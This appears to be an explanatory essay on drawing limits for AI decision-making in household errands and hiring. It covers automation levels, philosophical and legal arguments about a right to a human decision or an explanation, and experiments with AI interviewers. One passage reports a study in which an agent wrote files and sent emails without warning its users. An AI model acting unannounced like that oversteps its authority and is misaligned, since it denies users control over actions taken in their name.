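# Where to draw the line on AI decision-making in everyday tasks and hiring, and how that line moves

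## What is a red line for AI decision-making?

A red line for AI decision-making is a limit on what an AI system may decide that applies however well the system performs. For example, a rule that no AI may dismiss an employee is a red line if its supporters would keep it even for a system that made fewer mistakes than any manager. A conditional line depends on stated conditions, such as the stakes or the error rate, and moves when they change. For example, a family might let an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf) spend up to $50 without asking, then raise the limit after a few months without trouble.

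People draw such lines for themselves, employers draw them for their staff, and legislatures draw them for everyone. Many of the lines concern ordinary tasks such as groceries, travel, email and office work. Hiring is weightier because it is a consequential decision, meaning one that affects a person's access to something important, such as a job, a home, a loan or medical care. In hiring, unlike grocery shopping, the person who lives with the result is usually not the one who chose the AI.

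### Advising, acting and deciding

Engineers long treated automation as a choice between having a person do a task and having a machine do it. By 1999, when *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reported a study of people running a simulated control task, researchers were also discussing levels in between, partly as a way to keep the operator involved enough to notice trouble.

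*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software developers at Microsoft, uses a five-level scale adapted from the automation researchers Endsley and Kiris. The scale sorts tasks by who decides and who acts. The examples here follow one household task and one hiring task through all five levels, so that only the division of labour changes.

| Level | Person | AI | Weekly groceries | Screening job applicants |
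|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, no AI | Decides and acts | No role | Someone writes the list and places the order | A recruiter reads every application and picks whom to interview |
| L2, decision support | Decides and acts | Suggests | AI proposes a list; the person edits it and orders | AI scores applications; the recruiter chooses and writes to the applicants |
| L3, action after approval | Decides, and approves the result | Acts | AI fills the basket; the order goes through when the person taps "approve" | AI prepares the invitations and rejections; none go out until the recruiter signs off |
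| L4, action subject to veto | May veto | Decides and acts | AI orders every Thursday; the person can cancel | AI invites and rejects; the recruiter can reverse a result |
| L5, full automation | No role | Decides and acts | AI orders and pays, and nobody looks | AI invites and rejects, and nobody looks |

The step from L2 to L3 is the action boundary, where AI goes from only giving advice to doing the work. Bad advice does little harm until somebody follows it, but a wrongly filled basket is already a step towards a wrong delivery.

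The step from L3 to L4 is the decision boundary, where human approval becomes optional. If a busy person ignores the agent, they get no groceries at L3, but at L4 they get whatever the agent chose. The L4 veto is therefore useful only to the extent that the person has the time and information to use it.

Software can cross both boundaries before its user notices either. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw, found that participants were surprised when it wrote files or sent emails without warning. The study compares their reaction to that of aircraft crews whose cockpit automation did something correct but unexpected. An agent that writes and sends an email unannounced has both made a decision and acted on it, even if the email is good.

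*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses different terms for nearly the same levels. "Human-in-the-loop" means the AI cannot complete any task without a person's confirmation (roughly L3). "Human-on-the-loop" means it can work alone under normal conditions (roughly L4), and "human-out-of-the-loop" means it works alone under all conditions, including errors (L5).

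Some researchers have proposed alternatives to a single scale. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticises Sheridan and Verplank's influential ten-level scale from 1978 because it treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. The paper proposes measuring the two separately and aiming for high levels of both. A thermostat that adjusts itself all day within limits its owner set is a plausible household example. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had earlier proposed dividing a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so that each stage can have its own degree of automation. Choudhuri and colleagues considered a stage-by-stage scheme but kept the single scale because it gives each task one level that can be compared with others. That is reasonable for a survey, but a single level works less well when the degree of automation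 differs between stages, as it does in hiring.

### Subject, level and procedure

A red line drawn by subject bars AI from an entire topic, such as firing or disputes between colleagues. Such a rule is short and easy to remember, but it is unclear in borderline cases. For example, "no AI firing" leaves open whether a manager may dismiss the ten people an AI scored lowest.

A line by level limits how far AI may go on any task. "No AI above L3" would let software prepare every dismissal letter in the company as long as a person approved each one. This closes the gap about scores, at least on paper, but it relies entirely on the approval, and a manager could approve 200 letters in ten minutes and still comply with the wording.

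A procedural red line lets AI decide only if the affected person has protections such as notice, an explanation or an appeal to a human. For example, an AI may reject a loan application if the applicant can ask a person to review the decision. Because this review comes after the decision, it helps only people who learn about the decision and have the energy to contest it.

In practice people mix these kinds of line. For its report *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM, the American association for human resources (HR) professionals, asked HR staff which work should stay free of AI. One respondent drew the line by subject, listing final candidate evaluations, sensitive salary negotiations and critical feedback, but added that AI should "inform and support" those same processes. Taken literally, the respondent excluded AI from these processes and then allowed it at L2. The respondent presumably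 meant that a person must make the decisions, and most likely that a person must hold the conversations too.

Any of these lines can be red or conditional, and the wording does not always show which. "AI may reject applicants if they can appeal" sounds conditional, but the right to appeal is a red line if its supporters would insist on it even for a near-perfect system. Conversely, someone who says that AI must never screen applicants, and whose only stated reason is that today's tools are biased, has drawn a conditional line. You can tell which kind a line is by asking what evidence would persuade its supporters to move it.

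### Decisions about oneself and about others

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) opens with an imagined morning in which Maya's AI agent drafts a reply to her landlord, rebooks a cheaper flight, flags a forgotten subscription and proposes a dinner recipe. She approves all four with a tap. But she hesitates when the same agent offers to write up her therapy journal, adjust her blood-pressure medication and negotiate her pay.

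Whether or not Maya is right to hesitate over the medication, she can decide where to draw the line and does not have to justify it to anyone. She chose the agent, she would suffer most of the harm if it made a mistake, and she can change its permissions at any time. An outsider might worry that she does not understand the risk, but that is more a reason to inform her or make the product safer than to take the choice away.

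None of this applies to a job applicant. The employer picks the tool, sets the cut-off and saves the recruiter's time, but a good candidate whom the tool rejects bears the loss, often without knowing that a tool was involved. Maya also finds out quickly if her flight is on the wrong day, while an employer rarely learns anything about the people it turned away. User satisfaction is therefore decent evidence that an errand agent has the right amount of freedom, but very weak evidence about a hiring tool.

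Many cases fall in between. Maya's pay negotiation involves her manager, and a parent who hands a child's lessons to an AI tutor is choosing for someone else. In hiring, the people who choose to use AI are almost entirely separate from the people it affects.

### Who decided about the 480?

Recruiters usually divide hiring into sourcing (finding people and getting them to apply), screening (filtering or ranking applicants before interviews), assessment (tests and work samples) and interviewing, followed by the choice of whom to hire. AI can be used at nearly any of these stages. SHRM's *How AI Is Reshaping Talent Acquisition in 2026?* (2026) lists job posting, screening, skills matching, contact with candidates and interview scheduling as steps that automated pipelines can run.

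The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reports a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, in which only five applications in 100 reached an interview and AI filters rejected the vast majority. Greenhouse, which ran the survey, sells hiring software and was promoting AI interviews as the remedy, so the exact ratio deserves some caution, but it is surely true that few applications reach an interview. A promise that people will make the final choice therefore covers only the few applicants who get that far.

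Suppose 500 people apply for a job. A tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and interviews five of those applicants. Of the 495 people who don't get an interview, the recruiter rejects 15 after reading their applications, and nobody reads the applications of the other 480.

The employer would probably call this L2, because the tool suggests an order and the recruiter decides. That is accurate for the top 20 applicants but much harder to defend for the 480 who went unread. A different recruiter who also had time for 20 applications might choose different people to interview, but the same 480 would go unread. With a different ranking tool, the 480 would be a partly different set of people. So the tool determined which applicants went unread, while the recruiter determined how many. Whoever chose the ranking criteria also influenced which ones, but never considered any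 of the 480 individually.

On the five-level scale, those applicants were at L4 at best, since the recruiter could have scrolled down and chosen one of them. If the recruiter never scrolls down, they were effectively at L5. The same tool was at L2 for some applicants and at L4 or L5 for others. The four-stage scheme describes this better. The tool did all of the analysis and left the choice to the recruiter, but its analysis decided the outcome for 96 percent of the applicants. Anyone writing a rule against AI above L3 would have to decide whether reading the top 20 counts as approving the rejection of everyone else, and hiring laws differ on this.

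An employer could fairly reply that many applications went unread before ranking tools existed. In a survey by the recruitment company Howdy.com, reported in Cleanfax's *Most Hiring Managers Plan to Hire This Year*, 26 percent of hiring managers said they read only the first 100 applications they receive. A manager who did this with the 500 applications would leave the last 400 unread. Even a mediocre ranking on merit could easily be fairer than going by order of arrival. But this shows only that the tool may be an improvement, not that the recruiter made the decisions. The employer can still be answerable for 480 rejections that none of its staff considered one by one.

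The ambiguity may also help explain why surveys disagree about how often AI rejects people by itself. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a Resume Genius poll in which 6 percent of hiring managers said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports a poll in which 65 percent of respondents said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them. The samples and questions differ, and neither number is very reliable. Still, the recruiter with the 500 applicants could sincerely answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

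### How common AI is in 2026

The better surveys show that AI is common but far from universal. SHRM found in December 2025 that 39 percent of HR professionals worked in organizations that used AI in HR, and 27 percent in organizations that used it for recruiting. (Its report gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60 percent used AI in HR. Large employers also attract many applicants, so the share of applicants who encounter AI is probably higher than the share of employers who use it. Elsewhere, SHRM puts AI use in recruitment at 51 percent, based on its 2025 research, which is hard to reconcile with 27 percent unless the two figures have different bases. The best source on everyday use is Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults. It found that 49 percent use chatbots,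 24 percent use them daily, and 38 percent of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Fewer own household devices that act without asking each time; 13 percent have a robot vacuum that uses AI and 11 percent have a smart thermostat. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reports a June survey of 7,675 US adults in which only 8 percent used agents, though the public relations firm that published the survey sells companies help with appearing in AI answers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on usage data from OpenAI's Codex agent, found that a rising share of users hand over work that would take an experienced person more than a full day. In the European Union, 20.0 percent of businesses used AI for any purpose in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's official data portal.

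## Why keep a decision for people if a machine would decide better?

Suppose 1,000 good candidates apply for work. Recruiters would wrongly reject 200 of them, and an AI tool would wrongly reject 100. An employer that insists on human screening turns away 100 more good people than it had to, and few of them would think a recruiter's attention made up for losing an interview. Anyone who wants to keep the decision for people needs a reason they could give to those 100 applicants.

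These numbers are made up, but human decisions can certainly be inconsistent. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) cites research on US federal courts after 2005, when the Supreme Court let judges depart from sentencing guidelines that had been binding. By one estimate, the differences between judges doubled, and a defendant assigned a harsh judge by chance could get six extra months. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object that arguments from human failings overlook the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. They may be right, but their objection leaves open what those considerations are and whether a good enough machine could handle them.

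A performance objection to AI, such as "the tool marks down women," would disappear if the AI worked well enough. A principle objection would remain however well it worked, such as the view that no employee should lose a job unless a person made the decision. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz (2022), in *Is AI recruiting (un)ethical?*, draw a similar distinction between practices that always violate human rights and those that do so only under some conditions. They checked AI recruiting against five requirements (validity, autonomy, nondiscrimination, privacy and transparency) and found no inherent conflict with any of them. They do require the tool to outperform traditional hiring, and whether it does is an empirical question.

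We can better tell the two kinds of objection apart if we imagine a machine that never makes a mistake and ask what people could still reasonably complain about.

### Calculating and judging

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was startled by how quickly people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum (1976) distinguished deciding from choosing. He argued that deciding is a computation that somebody could eventually program, while choosing takes judgment, which draws on emotion and other things that no calculation contains.

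In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and even get some of them right, but held that they "ought not be given such tasks" because no human being should accept the basis on which they decide. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his answer to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI research, he also saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become. But a computer learns about the world differently from a person, so he expected its intelligence to remain alien to some human affairs. He also feared that patients of a computer psychotherapist would come to see themselves as objects.

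In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) denied that different experience prevents understanding. He pointed out that people who can neither see nor hear develop a view of the world much like everyone else's. The comparison is only partly convincing, since those people still have human bodies and families. But if the problem is that computers don't understand people, a computer that did would solve it, so this part of Weizenbaum's case is a performance objection after all.

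The worry about treating people as objects is harder to remove. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever language cannot describe.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

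Buchanan points out that people sometimes want anonymous treatment, as in voting. He adds that the argument, if pushed to extremes, ranks the worst human decision-maker above the best possible program.

This objection matters a good deal in screening, where a recruiter who gives each of 500 applications a few seconds sees a list of past employers, not a whole person. Such hurried reading also fails Weizenbaum's standard, and perhaps it should, but that is a reason to read applications properly rather than to prefer a hurried human to a machine. The standard is more persuasive for psychotherapy, or for telling someone that they have lost their job. Part of what the patient or employee needs there is another person's understanding, which a machine could not provide even if it always chose the right words.

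### Do people have a right to a human decision?

EU data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, which are those made without meaningful human involvement. Huq considers several justifications for such a right and rejects them all. He focuses on government decisions such as bail and welfare, but he lists hiring among the decisions machines could plausibly make.

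Huq finds the argument from accuracy easiest to dismiss. Machines tend to make fewer mistakes than people when there are many similar cases and good records of past ones. In one study of domestic violence cases, machine forecasts could have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20 percent to 10 percent. Huq also doubts that human decisions are more dignified, since it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine your flaws, rank you in a hurry and perhaps take a dislike to you. Many job applicants would agree. Mercy is discretionary by definition, so nobody can claim it as a right.

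Huq rejects the objection that a machine treats people as statistics rather than individuals, because a tool can take in individual facts and people generalise too. He accepts that statistics are a poor basis for blame. If your laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time, you can reasonably bet that it is blue now, but only someone who has looked can report that it is. Similarly, finding that an employee stole something requires evidence that depends on whether they did. But bail, parole and screening decisions are mostly predictions.

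The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. It seems she should have had a right to that human review.

Huq answers by looking at the whole system. People the machine classified correctly will also appeal, the reviewer cannot easily tell them from people it got wrong, like Catherine Taylor, and who appeals may depend more on wealth or education than on merit. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions worse. He would rather spend the money on testing and repairing the tool, and tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

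The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* agrees with Huq and suggests that the public, which now prefers human decisions, may eventually demand AI ones. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the European right has failed to deliver anything its supporters wanted, including accuracy and dignity. But he wants people to be involved in other ways, before and after individual decisions and in overseeing them. For an employer, that could mean consulting staff before buying a tool, hearing complaints afterwards and having someone supervise the whole process.

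Huq is persuasive about accuracy, but his argument against appeals applies poorly to hiring. A reviewer who wrongly overturns a bail prediction may free someone who goes on to commit a violent crime, while a recruiter who wrongly overturns a rejection at the screening stage adds one unnecessary interview. Suppose 100 rejected applicants ask for a second look and the recruiter interviews 15 of them, of whom only five deserved it. The employer has wasted perhaps ten hours, and five good applicants have a chance they would otherwise have lost. An appeal can therefore be worth having even if most of the rejections the recruiter overturns were correct.

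These arguments depend on the machine making mistakes. If it were perfect, nobody would need rescuing as Catherine Taylor did, and the only reason left to keep a person would be that people want to deal with one. Huq thinks this may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which today's children may not share. That is a bit dismissive, since people organise weddings and funerals around such preferences, but the preference is still a weak reason to make 100 good applicants miss an interview.

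### The right to an explanation

Even an applicant the tool was right to reject may want to know why. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to know on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which covers a person's ability to influence the rules they live under, to plan how to satisfy them, and to challenge mistakes and unfairness. One of her examples is IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to find poorly performing teachers. Its model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

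Vredenburgh argues that a right must protect a weighty and widespread interest, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only tolerable burdens. She thinks the interest is weighty wherever an institution has power over people who cannot realistically avoid it. She asks for two kinds of explanation. One states the rule and the reasons for it, so that people can object. The other describes what generally leads to success under the rule, so that people can plan. For example, an employer might disclose that it scores applicants on their experience with a certain machine because new staff must operate it unsupervised, and that people who take a particular course usually score well.

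Neither kind requires anyone to trace a single result through the software. Vredenburgh describes an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker who earned $24,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $2,000 every month, including the months when they properly claimed benefits. Anyone who knows the general method can see this flaw.

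An applicant who knows only the result is much worse off. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every application included a personality test, and every employer turned him down, though he was qualified. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and without knowing what a test is supposed to measure and why it matters for the job, they can hardly tell whether they have grounds to complain. Vredenburgh doesn't claim that this one case establishes a duty to explain most decisions in the labour market.

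The main reply is that requiring explanations can make decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that an explanation useful for self-advocacy must be both true and open to independent checking. But some decision-makers have to discover the right criteria while deciding. A small company hiring its first designer may learn what it wants only by meeting a few. If it had to state its criteria in advance and justify its choice by them, it would probably choose worse. Cordasco and Véliz find the same conflict in human and AI decisions. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may justify an explanation in particular cases.

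Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that anyone can extract the desired explanations from automated systems and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) proposes changing the AI's role. On this view, an opaque system can support even a high-risk decision if people can still explain the decision, but it should not largely replace their decision-making and leave them to check its outputs.

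The cost objection is stronger for the designer than for mass screening. An employer that applies one scoring rule to 500 people has already settled on its criteria and should be able to describe them. If it can't, because the tool inferred them from past hires and nobody knows what they are, it has a good reason to buy a different tool.

Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, because a rejected applicant would still need to know what to change and would still be entitled to dispute the rule. But the objection doesn't give people any special claim to make the decision. Vredenburgh applies the same demand to human bureaucracies, and her opening example is the one Josef K. faces in Kafka's *The Trial*.

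### Someone to answer for the decision

*The Limits of Computation* also quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 warning that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'". *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) raises a similar concern about chatbots. People have always relied on doctors and lawyers, but these experts have professional duties and their clients can hold them to account. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice may have no such recourse.

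People harmed by a bad decision usually want compensation, which insurance could cover, but they also want someone to admit that the decision was wrong, explain or defend it, and not repeat it. Software can produce the words of an apology, but it has no job or reputation to lose.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) therefore proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the fair procedure that US law requires of the state. The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a related argument about political power, summarised in MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*. He argues that the public must be able to know how those in power govern and to challenge them if need be, and that opaque systems may make this impossible.

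It doesn't follow that a person has to make each decision. A car company answers for faulty brakes even though its directors didn't fit them, and the employer with the 480 unread applications can likewise answer for those rejections. Buchanan thought in 1976 that a competent manager could use a program responsibly if they understood the basis for its decisions and remained able and willing to override them. But a recruiter who approves rejections in bulk can be blamed for them despite having had little chance to prevent any.

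Even if a machine made no errors, somebody would still have chosen what counts as a good applicant, and a rejected applicant could reasonably ask that person to defend the choice. So there is a case for a red line against decisions that nobody answers for. That line would still allow full automation (L5), provided that an identifiable employer accepts responsibility for the results and can change them.

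### When every employer uses the same tool

The arguments so far concern one decision at a time. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman consider many employers making the same decision. They argue that an arbitrary rejection is not usually a moral wrong in itself. An employer that turns you down for a silly reason has wasted an opportunity, but you can apply elsewhere. If all the other employers use the same algorithm, or different ones trained on the same data, they could all reject you for the same silly reason.

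Suppose 1,000 good applicants each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10 percent of them. The employers make 1,000 wrongful rejections in total, whether the mistakes are spread across many applicants or concentrated on the same ones.

| How the ten employers decide | Wrongful rejections in total | Good applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1,000 | Practically none (a chance of 1 in 10 billion each) |
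| Separately, with a common prejudice | 1,000 | About 11 |
| With one shared tool and one cut-off | 1,000 | 100 |

If the employers decide independently, about 650 of the applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but nearly everyone has plenty of other chances. If the employers share a tool, they all wrongly reject the same 100 applicants, who are left with no chance, while the other 900 face no wrongful rejections. Most applicants need only one job, so ten rejections for one person are surely worse than one rejection each for ten people.

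The middle row is included because real recruiters are not independent. It assumes that 100 of the applicants have a long gap in their work history, and that each recruiter rejects 80 percent of those and about 2 percent of everyone else. This prejudice is severe, but 89 of the 100 still get past at least one recruiter because recruiters are inconsistent. Such inconsistency is normally a reason to prefer machines, but here it protects some applicants.

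Suppose the shared tool improves and wrongly rejects only 5 percent. Wrongful rejections fall by half, to 500, but every employer still rejects the same 50 people. Employers and most applicants are better off than they were with independent recruiters, but those 50 are much worse off.

Employers can also lose out when many of them rely on the same algorithm, which Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan call algorithmic monoculture. As Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno summarise Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result, decision-makers who share an algorithm can end up worse off as a group even if it is more accurate for each of them alone. Roughly, if two employers rank candidates separately, the one that chooses second will often still get its own favourite. If they share a ranking, the second employer gets the runner-up, and the ranking's mistakes affect both employers' choices.

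How often this happens in hiring is much less clear. Behm's run of rejections resembles it, but similar tests from different suppliers, or bad luck, could also produce one. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite experiments in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made different people's work more alike. This is suggestive, but creative work is very different from recruitment. They expect the danger to depend on how few companies supply the models, how similar the outputs are and how closely people follow the advice. Employers that buy the same product may also give it different criteria or train it on different data, and either would spread the mistakes across different applicants.

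This objection is largely about performance, because a tool that made no mistakes would never wrongly exclude anyone. But it sets an unusually high standard, since a tool can be much better than any recruiter and still shut out more people completely. It supports a line that depends on how many employers share a tool, with remedies such as requiring a variety of tools or choosing at random among applicants close to the cut-off.

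### Accurate about what?

Even a perfectly accurate hiring tool would be accurate only about a particular outcome, such as future sales, a manager's ratings or how long people stay. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan raise this problem, among others, in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use the term "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They list seven recurring flaws and argue that these undermine the usual claim that such systems are legitimate because they are accurate, fair and efficient.

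Some of the flaws make a tool's predictions less accurate. The future is hard to predict, the population changes after the developers have collected their data, and a tool may work worse for some groups. Other flaws would remain even if the predictions were perfect. If managers give women lower ratings for the same work, a tool that predicts those ratings perfectly will reproduce the prejudice. A correct prediction may also be a poor guide to action. If a tool correctly predicts that applicants with long commutes will leave within a year, the employer could reject them or let them work from home.

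Huq opposes a right to a human decision, but he agrees with some of this. He thinks machines shouldn't decide where the data are missing or misleading, or where nobody can define the outcome of interest, and he gives attempts to score teachers as an example. He also thinks they shouldn't make decisions with an ethical component for the foreseeable future. He was writing in 2020 about tools that learn from past records. People now take moral dilemmas to chatbots, so this last limit looks less secure than it did.

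Recruiters use bad proxies too, one could reply to Wang and her colleagues. A recruiter who likes confident people is also predicting performance, but from worse evidence and without writing the formula down. An employer can at least inspect a tool's target and replace it. The critique therefore justifies asking employers to defend what they predict and why, and rejecting tools whose owners can't, but it doesn't establish that a person should decide instead.

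In some choices there may be no right answer to predict. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) applies the philosopher Ruth Chang's work to a person choosing between becoming an accountant and becoming a musician. Accountancy offers more security and music more artistic pleasure, and neither job seems better overall. They are not equally good either, because then adding $500 to the accountant's annual salary would make accountancy the better choice, and it doesn't seem to. Chang describes such options as "on a par". To choose between them, a person commits to being someone who puts security or art first, and the commitment creates a reason that did not exist before.

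An AI could easily pick one of the jobs, but Kozlovski argues that more data and computing power would not help it pick correctly, and that the person would have given up a chance to shape their own life. This is a clear objection of principle, and it also explains why high stakes alone are a poor test. Someone may happily let software trade large sums in stocks, where there is a definite result to aim for, and still want to choose between two modest flats themselves.

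A sceptic could say that the $500 test shows only that people are unsure which job is better, and that good advice might settle the question. A person can also get round the problem in practice by making one commitment themselves, to put security first, and letting an agent apply it to a hundred smaller choices.

The argument is weaker for hiring. A company deciding between a brilliant loner and a good collaborator may well face a hard choice, and if it leaves that choice to a tool, it gives up some say over what sort of company it is. But the loss is the company's, and it can make its commitment when it sets the criteria. The applicants have no obvious complaint if the two really were on a par.

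### What a perfect machine would leave unsettled

| Argument | What remains if the machine makes no mistakes | Line it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment differs from calculation | The need for another person's understanding, where that is part of the service | Red for therapy and similar work; weak for screening |
| Right to a human decision | Little except the wish to deal with a person | Conditional, on error rates and the cost of appeals |
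| Right to an explanation | The need to know the rule, plan for it and dispute it | Red, as a required procedure, if the cost is tolerable |
| Answerability | The need for someone to defend the criteria | Red, as a required procedure |
| The same tool everywhere | No wrongful exclusion | Conditional, on how many employers share a tool |
| Predictive optimization | Any gap between what the tool predicts and what matters | Conditional, on a defensible target |
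| Hard choices | The whole objection, since there is no correct answer | Red, but for the chooser to draw |

The two procedural red lines do little harm, since publishing a scoring rule and naming someone who will answer for it takes no interviews away from anybody. A red line that requires a person to make every decision can do much more harm, which is easier to justify when it falls on the people who want the rule. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes, and went back to human decisions that found far fewer. The residents arguably chose badly, but they were choosing about their own water. When an employer keeps a worse human process because its managers find it more humane, the harm falls on the good applicants it rejects, who had no part in the choice.

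## How well does AI choose in hiring?

The error rates used so far, such as 100 wrongful rejections against 200, were invented. Nobody knows the real rates for most hiring tools, but several experiments have measured what happens when AI takes over part of hiring.

The best of these studies, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), tested an AI interviewer that could not hire anyone. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

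The agent introduced itself as an AI, followed the same guide as the recruiters, and asked follow-up questions based on the applicants' answers. Applicants then took a test of their English and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Per 10,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
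|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 870 | 973 | 12% |
| Started the job | 563 | 662 | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 462 | 542 | 17% |

Few of the firm's recruiters had expected this. In a survey, 48 percent predicted that AI interviews would lower retention, and only 13 percent predicted that they would raise it.

In both groups, about 82 percent of the people who started the job were still there a month later, so the last row does not show that AI interviews found more loyal employees. The firm got more employees, who were about as likely to stay. That is a good result because making more offers to the same pool of applicants would normally mean accepting weaker ones. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report in the revised *Voice AI in Firms* that the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

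Part of the explanation is probably that the AI interviews covered more topics, a median of nine against five in the recruiters' own. The recruiters may also have been harsher in their own interviews. They ended far more of them early because an applicant failed some requirement, and they scored the AI interviews higher, mostly by giving medium scores instead of low ones. But if they had simply been more generous toward the AI-interviewed applicants, the extra employees would probably have left sooner, and there is no sign that they did.

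Of the applicants who had a choice, 78 percent picked the AI. This figure may be a little inflated because the AI called anyone who did not choose in time and explained how it worked before asking them to choose. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to pick it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled what happens if employers notice this pattern and treat the choice as information about ability. In their model, strong applicants gain and weak ones do worse than if they had been given no choice.

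In 5 percent of the AI interviews, the applicant refused to continue talking to a machine, and in 7 percent the system failed. However, among applicants who answered a survey, 3.3 percent of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 percent of the human group, though only 14 percent of those invited completed the survey.

All this comes from one company, entry-level jobs and a single month of employment. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that voice AI is probably best suited to structured roles with many applicants. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study ended.)

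### From asking questions to scoring answers

AI can also judge what applicants say. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI interviewer that rates each skill and writes a report for the recruiter. Two of the researchers work for micro1, the recruitment platform that makes the interviewer. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. Some recruiters saw the reports when drawing up their shortlists, and others saw only résumés and an automated résumé score. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed everyone on the shortlists.

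The manager passed 46 percent of the candidates shortlisted with the reports and 29 percent of the others. Because the samples were small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment, in a live recruitment round with 34,493 applicants, found a 20-point difference, with even more uncertainty. The reports probably helped partly by exposing exaggeration, since about a fifth of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI gave them the lowest possible rating. The researchers had no data on job performance, so a better candidate here means one more likely to pass another interview.

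In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters separately scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews for American technology jobs. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of whether people had found work and how senior they were. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer tended to influence how they scored the rest. The share of women was also over 10 percentage points higher in shortlists based on the AI's scores.

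This is the most direct evidence that AI can judge applicants better than recruiters do, though career success is only a rough measure of ability. Most of the hundred largest American companies also use this tool, so a high score might predict a job partly because other employers' software rates the same answers highly.

Accuracy figures don't count the applicants who drop out, and both studies found that many do. Avery and colleagues found that requiring applicants to record answers to set questions cut the share who continued by 53 percent, while a live online interview cut it by 20 percent. Many of the best-qualified applicants gave up, and women were more likely to give up than men. In the experiments by Aka and colleagues, about 75 percent of invited applicants never completed the AI interview. A tool may therefore choose very well from the applicants who remain but still leave the employer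 with a worse pool.

### What better predictions are worth

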